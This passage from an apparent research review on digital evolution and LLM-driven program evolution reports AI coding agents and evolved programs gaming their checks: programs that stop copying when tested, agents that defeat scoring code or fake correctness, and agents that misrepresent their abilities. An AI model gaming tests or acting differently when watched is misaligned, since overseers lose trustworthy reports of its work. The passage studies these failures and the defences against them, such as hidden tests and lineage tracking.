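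Two of Ray's design decisions made parasites possible. A program could write only to its own memory, but it could read and run the code of others. It also found pieces of code by searching for a short pattern, or template, and not by going to a numbered address. A parasite could then arise as follows:

1. Normal copying. The original program looks for the template 1111 at its beginning and 1110 at its end. From their positions it calculates its length, 80, and reserves a block of memory of that size. It then calls its copying code, which begins with the template 1100.
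2. The error. One flipped bit turns 1100 into 1110, the template that marks the end. The mutant now measures itself as 45 instructions long, and only those 45 go into its offspring.
3. The missing part. The offspring can measure itself and reserve memory, but it has no copying code.
4. Use of a neighbour. The offspring searches for the template 1100 in the surrounding memory, typically up to 200–400 instructions away. If a complete program is there, the offspring's processor runs that program's copying code. The processor still holds the offspring's own position and length, so the code copies the parasite.

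The parasite uses its host's copying code without taking any of the host's processor time. Ray told the University of Delaware's Messenger that this was like reading another person's newspaper. But the parasite competes with the host for space, and it has only 45 instructions to copy. When hosts become rare, most parasites fail to find copying code within range. These failures count as errors, which cause the reaper to kill the parasites sooner, and the hosts recover. If mutation is switched off, the two populations rise and fall in a regular cycle.

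Runs with mutation also produced programs of 79 instructions that resisted the parasite, which died out among them. A parasite of 51 instructions could live with these hosts, although 14 other parasites of the same length could not.

"Hyper-parasites" exploited parasites that ran their copying code. The code continued into the hyper-parasite's reproduction routine instead of returning control to the parasite. This routine measured the hyper-parasite and stored its position and length in the parasite's processor, which from then on made copies of the hyper-parasite. The hyper-parasite could then produce two offspring at once, one with its own processor and one with the parasite's (Ray, 1996).

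This drove the parasites to extinction. Shorter programs of 61 instructions later replaced the survivors. They could reproduce only next to similar programs, because each used a template at the end of its neighbour to get back to its own beginning. Cheaters of 27 instructions then settled between the neighbours and captured the processors passing from one to the other. The whole sequence took about a billion executed instructions.

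### How much the rules contributed

Ray (1991) argues in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* that self-copying programs are free to "invent their own fitness functions". Parasites that used other programs' code evolved because doing so happened to leave more copies. Ray had not expected them and gave no points for this behaviour.

Parasitism still depended heavily on the system's rules. The 45-instruction mutant could reproduce only because programs could run each other's code, and parasites proliferated mainly when Ray allocated processor time in a way that favoured short programs. A single error was also enough to produce a working parasite because, unlike a reciprocating robot, it needed only to lose code that every neighbour still had.

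Avida, which Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown began in 1993, starts, like Tierra, with a hand-written program that copies itself. By default, Avida's programs cannot access each other's memory, so parasites like Tierra's cannot arise. Programs earn extra running time by performing set calculations, such as logical operations on pairs of numbers, and those that do so usually copy themselves sooner.

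These rewards partly bring back scoring, because the experimenter decides which calculations earn extra time. This is useful for studying how complex abilities evolve. In 2003, for example, Richard Lenski, Ofria, Robert Pennock and Adami described how programs built on simpler operations to evolve the ability to test whether two numbers were equal. But because the experimenter chooses what to reward, a calculation appearing in Avida is weaker evidence of spontaneous invention than parasites appearing in Tierra.

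Researchers can add parasites to Avida that live inside a host and use its processor time. In one version, a parasite can infect a host only if both perform at least one of the same calculations, so a host can evolve resistance by giving up a calculation. This rule lets researchers see exactly why an infection succeeded or failed, but it also means they have specified in advance what counts as exploitation. They do not specify all behaviour in Avida, since some programs evolved to behave differently when tested.

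### Why causes are hard to isolate

Many parts of an open system change together. *Digital Evolution for Ecology* (Dolson and Ofria, 2021) describes evolving communities as webs of feedback loops and chance events, where adding a single property, such as spatial structure, can completely change the outcome.

Ray suggests that cooperation evolved in Tierra because the programs that survived the hyper-parasites were closely related. This explanation fits Hamilton's rule. But the cooperators were 24% shorter than the original program, and Ray also thinks that selection favoured cooperation because it allowed this reduction. Both explanations may be right, but we cannot tell from the history of one population how much each contributed. In the robot experiments on altruism, by contrast, the researchers set relatedness, cost and benefit separately before evolution began.

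Ray also ran experiments with mutation switched off, changing one thing at a time. He put hosts of 20 different lengths together, and after 30 million instructions only the eight shortest remained. When he repeated the run with the 45-instruction parasite added, 16 lengths remained, including the parasite's own. This suggests that parasites help preserve diversity, perhaps by holding back the most common hosts. However, this compares only two runs, in a system where Ray also saw competing populations fluctuate chaotically.

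### Self-replicators from random code

Tierra and Avida both begin with a program that can already copy itself, but other researchers have tried to start without one. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) mentions that John Koza found self-copying programs by random search and then evolved them further. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues started with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions, and the rest did nothing when executed.

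In each round, the software joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program, and then separated them. A program could overwrite its own code or its partner's. The software had no fitness function and never added or removed a program, so a program could multiply only by writing itself over others. Running these programs can change their rules, whereas the robots and game-playing programs have fixed rules.

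Self-replicators took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds. The proportion was about the same without random mutation. In another 1,000 runs, they took over within the first 128 rounds only three times, which suggests that few self-replicators were present from the start. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-replicators arose mainly because programs modified themselves and each other.

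How readily self-replicators arose depended heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth that allows a self-replicator of one byte, one took over within 1,000 rounds in nearly every run. In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, the shortest self-replicator the researchers could write had 60 bytes, and none ever arose by itself. None arose in a variant of SUBLEQ that allowed one of 25 bytes, either. When the researchers inserted a self-replicator in either language, it often took over quickly, so the obstacle was its first appearance, as with reciprocity in robots.

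Two years later, some of the same researchers revised their explanation. The 2024 study detected self-replicators when they took over the population, so it could not separate when they first appeared from when they spread. Even a hand-written self-replicator took over only 22% of the time. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, instead tested individual programs by running them repeatedly with random partners and checking whether most of their bytes survived.

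With interacting programs, the first self-replicator appeared after an average of 5 million tested programs. The researchers compared this with random mutation of programs that never interacted:

| Values of the mutated bytes | 1% of bytes mutate at each step | All bytes mutate at each step |
|---|---|---|
| All 256 equally likely | 440 million | 29 million |
| Half are instructions | 4.1 million | 450,000 |
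| Half are instructions or the number 64 | 990,000 | 94,000 |

The left-hand column is the fairer comparison, because interaction also changed about 1–2% of bytes at a time before a takeover. In that column, mutation is almost 90 times slower than interaction if all values are equally likely, but slightly faster if half the new bytes are instructions. So interaction speeds up the search, but a simple change in the kind of mutation speeds it up at least as much. The researchers had some idea of what would help, though, and added the number 64 because it makes it easier for a program to copy itself to exactly the right place in its neighbour.

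Interaction is still necessary for a takeover, since a program that never meets another cannot overwrite it. Knierim and colleagues also prevented programs from building long sequences from fragments that earlier programs had copied. Self-replicators still appeared, a little more slowly under the strictest of these limits, but they no longer spread through the population.

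## Case reports of evolved programs that exploited their tests

Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, tried to stop its programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He screened every mutant in a separate test, and programs evolved that stopped copying themselves during the test. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes this case and 31 others in which evolved programs surprised the people who bred them.

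The organisers of the collection asked for stories on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose the best. Most accounts come from the researchers involved, but nobody counted the runs in which nothing odd happened. The stories therefore prove that such behaviour can arise, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does. Lehman and colleagues believe it is common, and point out that papers usually leave out failed attempts, which would hide many cases.

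The details also vary in reliability. According to the collection, some of the blue-light robots lit up after finding food but hid the light by driving behind the food source. This claim rests on a personal communication, and the collection includes no measurements of the hiding. The claim is compatible with the published study, in which a minority of robots kept signalling at food.

### Programs that stopped copying when tested

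Ofria wanted to study how programs evolve to withstand harmful mutations without also evolving to copy themselves faster. Avida gives programs extra running time for performing calculations on input numbers, so a mutation that adds a calculation can speed up copying. Ofria's software paused at every mutation, ran the mutant in an isolated environment and measured how fast it copied itself. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the software deleted it.

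Copying rates stayed constant at first, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers, and that the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Lehman and colleagues do not list the mutations involved, but two would be enough:

1. A halt. A mutation makes a program stop copying when it receives certain numbers, which happen to be the ones in the test. The mutant is slower than its parent there, so it passes. In the main population it seldom receives those numbers, so the halt does it little harm.
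2. A speed-up. One of its descendants gains a mutation that makes it copy faster. In the test, neither this mutant nor its parent copies at all, so the software detects no improvement and lets the mutant through.
3. Spread. In the main population, the new mutant copies faster than its neighbours and its descendants take over.

The first mutation is close to neutral, like the ones that make it easier for defectors to spread in a population of tit-for-tat players. It would have had no particular advantage without the screening, which eliminated programs that became faster if the test detected the change. The screening therefore favoured programs whose increase in speed went undetected.

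To behave this way, a program needs only an instruction whose effect depends on an input number, much as tit for tat's reply depends on the last move. It does not have to represent the test or Ofria. Lehman and colleagues compare the behaviour to playing dead in front of a predator, but it fits the definition of functional deception only loosely, because the screening software has no fitness to lose.

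Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the main environment. This helped, but copying rates still rose, because programs evolved that performed the useful calculations only some of the time. A program that does so half the time has an even chance of appearing no faster than its parent when tested. The software tested programs only when they mutated, so a mutant that passed once was not tested again, and neither were its exact copies.

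The solution was to track copying rates along each line of descent and remove any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. The software now measured copying speed in the environment where it affected survival, so copying slowly in a separate test no longer helped.

### High scores without the task

In many of the other stories, a program behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, but meets the written criterion in a way the experimenter had not considered. GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. Researchers tried it on a faulty sorting program, using tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. Disabling a sorting program probably takes far fewer changes than fixing it,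 so random mutation is likely to reach the false solution first.

Selection played little part in another story about program repair. The score measured how closely a program's output matched the correct answers, which were in files on the same computer. A random mutation made one program delete those files, and the scoring software then gave full marks to that program and all its peers, so the deletion gave it no advantage over them.

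Correcting one flaw in a scoring rule can expose another. Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that never moved. Krcah then scored how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some creatures evolved a heavy head on a long pole. They toppled head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air, which raised the score nearly tenfold without any jumping.

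Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that could change their connections during life, and randomised which objects were edible in each generation so that the networks would have to learn. But the best networks ignored most of their sensory input and followed a fixed rule instead. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could succeed by reversing its response after each reward or punishment, which required remembering only one event. The researchers solved the problem by randomising the order of the objects.

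### Accidents of the simulator and the laboratory

Selection can also favour behaviour that works only because of an error in the simulated physics. Karl Sims evolved virtual swimmers in a simulator whose calculations became inaccurate during fast movements. Creatures that rapidly twitched small body parts gained energy from these errors and swam at impossible speeds.

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a later simulator that saved computing time by taking larger time steps for creatures with fewer cells. Creatures evolved with only a few cells, and parts of them sank into the ground between steps. The simulator pushed those parts back out, and the repeated pushes moved the creatures along. The researchers had to increase the damping, raise the creatures' minimum size and change how the simulator chose its time steps.

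Programs that exploit flaws in a simulator fail outside it, sometimes dangerously. Robert Feldt evolved software for braking aircraft as they landed on a carrier, and evolution produced near-perfect solutions almost at once. They applied a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero. Since the score rewarded low stress on the aircraft and pilot, this violent braking received perfect marks.

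Evolving programs on real hardware avoids simulator errors, but the programs can still come to depend on incidental features of the test setup. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to distinguish two frequencies, and after 5,000 generations it did so perfectly. However, it worked only at the laboratory's temperature and relied on manufacturing quirks of that chip. Its performance even fell when Thompson disabled parts of the chip that were not connected to the main circuit.

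In the cases of Thompson's chip, Ofria's test inputs and the alternating food, a condition stayed the same throughout evolution, so selection never penalised programs that relied on it. The obvious remedy is to vary such conditions. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved light-seeking behaviour on a group of physical robots, some of which moved towards the light by spinning. Spinning looked inefficient, but it coped better with small hardware differences between robots than the standard design did.

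Random noise in simulated sensors and motors has a similar purpose, because a control program that needs exact values will then score badly. But the noise has to cover the differences between simulated and real robots that matter. Waibel's simulator included some randomness in collisions, and the evolved teams still scored lower on real robots.

Tests on real robots can reveal conditions that the simulator's designer left out. In the maze experiment that Floreano and Keller review, robots evolved to drive at about half their maximum speed. Their sensors updated only every 300 milliseconds, so faster robots hit the walls more often. Evolution in a simulator with instantaneous sensors would probably have favoured faster driving, and the first trials on real robots would have exposed the error. Lehman and colleagues also advise researchers to watch what their evolved programs do. Krcah's scores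 looked like a great success, but watching the creatures showed that they were toppling over.

### Coding agents that evolved to beat the check

In more recent cases, a language model writes the changes to a program, and a score determines which versions the model builds on. The changes are not random, but selection can still favour a version that raises the score without doing the task. Researchers usually call this "reward hacking", a term from reinforcement learning.

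In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues evolved coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write and edit software. The model stayed fixed while the code around it changed. In a side experiment, the researchers tried to fix a fault in which the model made up the results of tools it had not run. One agent reached the maximum score of 2.0 after two modifications in its lineage, but it did so by defeating the check, without fixing the fault. The second-best agent, which scored 1.67, had made real progress on the fault. Selection by score alone would have favoured the first agent. The agents could not see the checking code in this experiment, and Zhang and colleagues found that such exploitation was more frequent when they could.

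Exploits can also mislead researchers. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) describes a system that evolved faster code for graphics processors. Outside analysts could not verify the speed-ups, and Sakana AI then acknowledged that the system had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code to avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports two failures in which evolved programs broke rules the software did not enforce. The researchers discarded the top-scoring program from one run and reported an earlier one instead.

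*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a "cheating phenomenon" in work with AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary coding system. Some problems require a condition to hold everywhere, such as a function being positive, but a computer may check it only at selected points. A candidate can then pass the check while violating the condition between those points.

One undetected exploit can affect a whole evolutionary search. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that a program with a falsely high score may become the parent of many others, which inherit the exploit. The paper's system uses a second agent to inspect each candidate and bars suspected cheats from becoming parents. This should help, but it is a screening rule like Ofria's, and selection will favour any exploits that get past the inspector.

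Other defences vary the test or hide it. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) accepts a program as correct only if it passes with different input sizes, starting values and random seeds. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, recommends hiding the scoring code from the language model and testing the winning programs on new data. It also recommends fixed random seeds, which make scores repeatable but keep test conditions constant, as in Ofria's first test, so the final check on new data is more important. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) combines automatic checks with written instructions to the model, but does not rely on the instructions to enforce anything.

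### Attempts to measure the rate

For coding agents, unlike the older cases, researchers have begun to measure how often scores improve without a real gain. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* compares the scores agents could see with their results on hidden tasks. The visible score rose without any real improvement in 73.8% of attempts to speed up graphics-processor code and 46.8% of attempts at a set of algorithm problems. The rate of reward hacking rose from 26.4% after 10 optimisation steps to 57.8% after 100.

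In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026), Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues rescored programs from four evolutionary systems on private tests. Two of the systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems, so their gains on the public tests did not carry over. On one programming-contest problem, one system gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while another lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen.

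These figures probably overstate deliberate-looking exploits like those in the case reports, because a program can also do badly on new tests for ordinary reasons. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. It gave coding agents visible tests of individual features, kept back tests that combined them, and counted the whole difference between the two pass rates as reward hacking. One agent did produce a 2,900-line "compiler" that only stored answers to the visible tests, but other programs may have failed the hidden tests because the agent could not get the features to work together. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if lack of skill were part of the cause. More searching did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings it widened it.

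Selection can also work against exploitation if it uses results that the agents never see. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, let agents improve code using a public score, but kept a new version of the agent only if it did better on hidden data. During an eight-day run, the rate of reward hacking on a separate family of tasks fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for an agent that engineers had developed over two years. These figures come from a single run. The researchers had not selected for honesty, but a version that raised only the public score gained nothing, so selection would be expected to reduce reward hacking.

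## Experiments in which a language model writes the mutations

Most random changes to a working program damage it. A language model can take the whole program into account before changing it, and it was trained on a great deal of code and strategy written by people, so more of its changes leave the program working and some improve it. Variation is therefore informed rather than blind, but selection works the same way.

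Results are harder to interpret when a language model writes the mutations. In the Price equation, one term measures selection and the other measures how offspring differ from their parents. Random mutation tends to make the second term negative for any useful trait. A language model can make it positive, so a population may improve even if selection has no effect. Suppose the software replaces six of 12 agents in each generation without regard to how generous they are, and the rewritten strategies give away 4 percentage points more than the old ones. Average generosity then rises by 2 points a generation.

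### Core War programs written by a language model

Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, used informed variation in Core War, the game in which programs try to crash one another in a shared memory. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote and rewrote the programs. The process starts with one program, and each round adds a champion:

1. Sorting by behaviour. The software keeps an archive divided into cells, according to how many processes a program starts and how much of the memory it uses. Each cell holds only the best program of its kind.
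2. Rewriting. The software picks a program from the archive at random. The language model receives this program, a short manual for the Core War language and an instruction to make changes that could improve performance. It does not receive the results of any battles.
3. Battle. The new program fights all the earlier champions at once.
4. Replacement. The new program enters the archive if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the program already there.
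5. A new champion. After many repetitions, the best program joins the list of opponents for the next round.

A battle between N programs awards N points at a constant rate, split equally at each moment among the programs still running. If one of two programs crashes the other halfway through, it gets 1.5 points and its opponent gets 0.5.

The archive protects programs that score poorly but could lead to better ones. When the researchers put all programs into a single cell, so that only the best survived, performance fell, especially in later rounds.

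The researchers first evolved programs for a single round against each of 294 human-written programs. For 283 of them, or 96%, at least one evolved program won or tied. The average evolved program beat or tied with only 27.9%, which suggests that most had adapted to the one opponent they evolved against. Evolution still contributed a lot, because a program that the model wrote in one attempt beat an average of 1.7%.

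The researchers ran the full process 96 times from different human-written starting points and tested the champions against 317 human-written programs they had not faced before. Champions from later rounds tended to be more general, beating or tying with a larger share of these programs. One evolved program beat 80% of them.

As in the predator and prey experiments, older opponents made cycles less common. The researchers counted sets of three champions in which the first beat the second, the second beat the third and the third beat the first. The number of these sets was 77% lower when new programs faced up to ten earlier champions instead of only the latest. But unlike the robots, the Core War programs became more general even when they faced only the latest champion. This may be because each round's archive started with all the earlier champions, so old solutions remained available.

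Independent runs also grew more alike in behaviour, which the researchers measured by how well each champion did against every human-written program. This trend was weak and appeared only when the researchers combined many runs. The source code did not become more alike. Sakana AI, where some of the researchers work, compares this similarity in behaviour but not code to birds and bats evolving wings separately, in its summary *Digital Red Queen*.

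Kumar and colleagues think selection for similar functions probably caused this convergence. But the same language model rewrote the programs in every run, so the kinds of changes it tends to make could also have led the programs to behave similarly. One could test this by having the model rewrite programs for many rounds while the software selects survivors at random.

The researchers acknowledge that they could have used random changes to instructions, addresses and numbers instead of a language model. They chose not to because most such changes produce programs that are invalid or do nothing useful, so a practical search needs some prior knowledge of what works.

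The model did not need much expertise in Core War. The game's language, Redcode, is rare in training data, as the 1.7% success rate suggests, and larger models did not do significantly better in preliminary tests. The model may have helped mainly by providing a steady supply of code that ran.

### Passing strategies to the next generation

Language models can also be the players. In these experiments, the model's weights (the connection strengths set by training) stay the same, and agents differ only in the text they receive.

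Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had 12 language-model agents play a donation game. Each agent started with 10 units. In every round, the software paired the agents, and one member of each pair, the donor, chose how much to give the other, the recipient, which received twice that amount. No two agents met more than once, so an agent could not repay its donor directly. Donors could see how much the recipient had given in its last turn as donor, how much its partner in that turn had given before that, and so on for up to three rounds.

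After 12 rounds, the six agents with the most units survived. The researchers gave six new agents the survivors' strategies and scores and told each to modify this advice into its own strategy. They repeated this for ten generations and ran each model five times, with and without an option to spend x units to take 2x from the recipient.

| Model | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
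| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Cooperation rose in three of five runs | More runs improved |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Some runs improved, then collapsed | Resources fell; agents punished in 14% of encounters |
| GPT-4o | Cooperation fell slightly in all five runs | Little change |

In the three successful runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first-generation agents gave away an average of 50% to 54% of their units, compared with 44% and 47% in the two failed runs. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation has to start above some threshold. This would fit the theory of reciprocity, but five runs are too few to establish that a threshold exists.

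The strategies also grew more complicated. One from the tenth generation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet opened with a donation of 62%, weighted three earlier donations differently and gave less to recipients who had been stingy. It also called for larger donations in the last 14% of rounds. The agents did not know how many rounds there would be, so this rule never took effect, much like the unused genes in Axelrod's tables.

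It is unclear how much of the change came from selection. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had received, while with GPT-4o they were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that the models may have biased the mutations in this way, and that ruling this out would require comparing new agents against a fixed background population.

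### Which conditions favoured cooperation

Models can also write a complete strategy before the game begins, which makes the result more like Axelrod's programs. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation*, Willis, Du and Leibo (2025) had models write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and found that the format of the request affected whether aggressive or cooperative strategies did better.

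*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) covers larger groups and newer models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini). The strategies were either collective or selfish, and successful ones spread by copying. The table gives the resulting share of collective strategies. In evolutionary models of this kind, β usually sets how strongly copying favours higher scorers.

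| Game | 4 players, β = 0.25 | 64 players, β = 0.25 | 4 players, β = 4 | 64 players, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 53% | 23% | 18% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 26% | 24% | 24% | 3% |
| Common-pool resource | 61% | 36% | 12% | 6% |

Collective strategies did worst when groups were large and β was high. This makes sense for games with a shared pool, because each member of a large group gets back only a small part of what it contributes.

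Who plays whom also affects cooperation. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* describes 50 GPT-4o agents that played the repeated prisoner's dilemma with strategies written in ordinary language. Over 100 generations of copying and mutation, cooperation persisted in every network the researchers tried. It was highest in networks where a few agents had many connections and most had few. It fluctuated widely when everyone played everyone else, or when all the agents were connected to a single hub.

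The language in which the strategies were written also affected the outcome. Populations with Hindi strategies shifted towards defection, those with French strategies fluctuated most, and those with English strategies kept a balanced mixture. Translating a strategy should not change the payoffs, so these differences probably come from how the model interprets or rewrites text in each language. Similarly, results from the experiments with game tables and robots depended on how genomes encoded behaviour.

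*CoopEval*, a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation, found that more capable models tended to act more selfishly in social dilemmas. But the arrangements it tested for encouraging cooperation worked better under evolutionary pressure to maximise individual payoffs. Selection can therefore favour cooperation among selfish agents if the rules reward it.

### Selection without a goal in the instructions

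In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) more carefully separated the effects of selection from the model's own tendencies. Twenty agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that come before each task. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, received no feedback and were not told how payment worked.

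Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent paid 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) that it produced. Agents went bankrupt when their balance fell below zero, and the software replaced them with mutated copies of prompts from the five most profitable survivors. The model that wrote the mutations was instructed to vary the prompt, with no mention of profit, accuracy or length.

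In the third condition, nothing earned or cost money. The software removed two agents at random in each round and copied random survivors. Any trend there would have to come from the rewriting or from chance. These are the averages over ten runs of each condition:

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
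| Charge for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random removal | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

At first, agents lost about the same amount in both markets. An agent with 37% accuracy lost an average of 215 units a round in the first market, and one that used 309 tokens lost an average of 209 in the second. Either would typically go bankrupt in its fifth round. To break even, an agent needed 80% accuracy in the first market or answers of 100 tokens in the second.

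Accuracy collapsed in the second market, although nothing there rewarded wrong answers. Agents that wrote out their working were more often right but used more tokens, so selection for short answers removed the working that made them accurate. The surviving prompts included phrases such as "You are a silent calculator". In the robot experiments, mutations could similarly affect both foraging and sharing.

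Such controls matter because the rewriting itself may favour longer, more accurate answers, which Pilgrim and colleagues could not rule out. Under random removal, accuracy rose by 29 points, about half the rise in the market with fines, though with only ten runs this trend was not statistically significant. Final accuracy was significantly higher in the market with fines than under random removal, but token use was not. The evidence for selection is strongest in the market that charged for tokens, where accuracy and token use both moved against the trend under random removal.

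### Whether these agents learn

None of these agents learns, if learning means changing the weights. Researchers can use evolution strategies to change a model's weights, but they did not do so in these experiments. However, a language model's behaviour also depends on its context, the text it can take into account at one time. Tit for tat needs only one bit of memory to store the opponent's last move, while a context can hold a whole new strategy.

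Pilgrim and colleagues' agents most closely resemble the programs in the older experiments. Each agent kept the same system prompt for life and began each problem with no record of the previous one. It could reason through a problem before answering, but it could not learn from one problem to the next, so the population adapted only as agents were replaced.

In the donation game, the context changed from round to round, but each prompt repeated the strategy the agent had written at the start of the generation. Adjusting a donation to a recipient's past behaviour was therefore like tit for tat's reply to the last move. The new agents did learn from the survivors' advice when they wrote their strategies. This learning happened before they played, so it also served as inheritance, but it involved much more than copying with random errors. The agents also knew that the top half would survive,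 whereas Pilgrim and colleagues' agents had no information about selection.

In other experiments, the agents clearly learn during their lifetimes. In *Evolving Deception*, agents bid for contracts, reflected on the results and rewrote their own instructions. Some began to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that each agent changed individually, without selection in a population. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) compares both kinds of process. Its rule-based agents copy the parameters of higher-scoring agents with small mutations. Its language-model agents propose norms in words, vote on them and adjust their behaviour to the outcomes they observe.

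Agents can adapt even when their context is cleared between turns. In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems* (Jones and Hauert, 2026), groups of three agents had no context from earlier turns, but they could send messages and edit a shared store of text that gradually decayed. The agents cooperated and developed ways to manage the store. They could build on earlier work because the record of it was outside them, much as termites respond to what other termites have built.

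Researchers can test whether an agent's learning is stored in its text by restoring the original text, including any shared notes, and checking whether the original behaviour returns. If it does, whatever the agent learned was in the text. Researchers who want to study selection alone can restore the text after every task.

### What the results imply for random mutation

Selection acts on a strategy's score, regardless of how the strategy arose. Experiments with language models can therefore show which strategies spread under particular rules, and how group size, networks or older opponents affect the outcome. They can also show a population adapting to a rule that none of its members has been told about, as in the token market.

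These experiments provide much less evidence about whether random mutation would have found the same strategies. A language model can write "help only those who have helped others" in one step, because reciprocity is a familiar idea with a short description. The model can therefore skip the intermediate stages that prevented reciprocity from evolving in André and Nolfi's robots.

Familiar games make this problem worse. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) report that, even without selection between generations, language models do particularly well in repeated games that reward self-interest, such as the prisoner's dilemma. Vallinder and Hughes warn that some games may appear more often in one model's training data than in another's. A cooperative strategy that spreads among such agents may be one that people worked out decades ago.

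Leaving the goal out of the mutation instructions does not remove the language model's prior knowledge. In Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment, the market with fines produced prompts instructing agents to work step by step and double-check their calculations. Nobody had suggested this to the model, but it is common advice. Random changes to the letters of the original prompt would mostly have produced spelling mistakes.

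A little information about useful changes can greatly speed up a search, as it did when Knierim and colleagues set half of the mutated bytes to instructions. A language model supplies far more. To measure its contribution in Core War, researchers could run the same selection process with random changes and count how many more programs it takes to reach the same score. Kumar and colleagues' main experiments do not include this comparison.

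## How selection over generations differs from reinforcement learning

Engineers who want a program to act well usually turn to reinforcement learning, which changes one program according to the rewards that its own actions earn. Like an evolutionary algorithm, it can start from more or less random behaviour and end with a program that cooperates, retaliates or hides. The two procedures get there differently:

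| | Selection over generations | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | Genomes, between programs | Actions, between one attempt and the next |
| What earns a score | A whole life | Single actions or stretches of behaviour |
| When the control program changes | When a genome is copied | During training, in response to the program's own experience |
| What carries over | The genome, with random errors | The current program, including whatever it has learned |

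The term "reinforcement learning" causes some confusion because it can mean either a type of problem (getting as much reward as possible without instructions) or the methods researchers developed for it. An evolutionary algorithm can solve the problem without being one of those methods. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017), for instance, lists evolution strategies among the main approaches to reinforcement learning problems. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm call the term a "catch-all" for learning in which information about past payoffs shapes an agent's future choices.

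Even that broad definition excludes the programs in Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. The "reinforcement learning" in the title refers to evolutionary algorithms and particle swarms, a search method in which candidate solutions move towards the best ones found so far. The resulting tables, automata and small neural networks took the top 11 places by median score among 176 strategies in a tournament repeated 50,000 times. The programs' rules never change during play, although Harper and colleagues write that the best three "do learn to quickly retaliate" against weak opponents.

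### Credit for an action and credit for a life

Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, set the mathematics of the two approaches side by side. Both have to estimate how a small change in a program's parameters θ, such as the connection strengths of a neural network, would affect its average score F. Policy-gradient methods, a common kind of reinforcement learning, do this by making the actions random:

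∇F(θ) = E[R(a) × ∇ log p(a; θ)]

The symbol ∇ gives the direction of parameter change that increases a quantity fastest. R(a) is the total reward for a sequence of actions a, and p(a; θ) is the probability that the program chooses that sequence. The logarithm turns this probability into a sum with one term per action, so the method can adjust each action separately. In the simplest version, every action receives credit for the total reward. Most practical versions credit an action only with the rewards that follow it, and often give less weight to distant rewards.

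Evolution strategies make the parameters random instead:

∇F(θ) = (1/σ) × E[F(θ + σε) × ε]

Here ε is a list of random numbers, one for each parameter, and σ sets the size of the changes. Suppose a program has one parameter and σ is 0.1. If raising the parameter by 0.1 gives a score of 12 and lowering it by 0.1 gives 8, the estimate is (12 − 8)/(2 × 0.1), or 20 points per unit, so the parameter should go up. The method uses only the final score of each altered program and does not identify which of the program's actions earned the points.

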